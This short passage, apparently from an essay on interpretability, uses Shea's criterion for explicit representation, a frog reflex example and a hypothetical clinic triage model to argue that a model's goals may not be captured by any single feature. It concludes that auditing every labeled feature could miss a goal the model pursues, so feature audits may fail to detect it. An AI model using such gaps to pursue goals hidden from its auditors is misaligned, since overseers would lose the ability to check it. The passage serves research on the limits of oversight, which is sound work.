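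Shea's criterion for explicit representation is that a separate property of the vehicle must correspond to what it represents, and later processing must rely on that correspondence. He also describes a frog that can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body after its brain has been destroyed. Its success at wiping doesn't show whether it has an internal state that tracks where the irritant is or just a collection of direct circuits from skin to muscle.

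The clinic's model could likewise learn to send most patients in danger to the nurse through hundreds of small rules, such as one for "chest" near "pain" and another for "can't" near "breathe". The model would then have no feature that refers to danger. Researchers might still find a direction that correlates with danger, because the rules' outputs add up to one decision, but that direction could represent only the decision to call the nurse. This possibility also limits a proposed safety strategy in which researchers list all of a model's features and check that each is harmless, because the model could pursue a goal that none of the features represented, even if every feature were labeled accurately.
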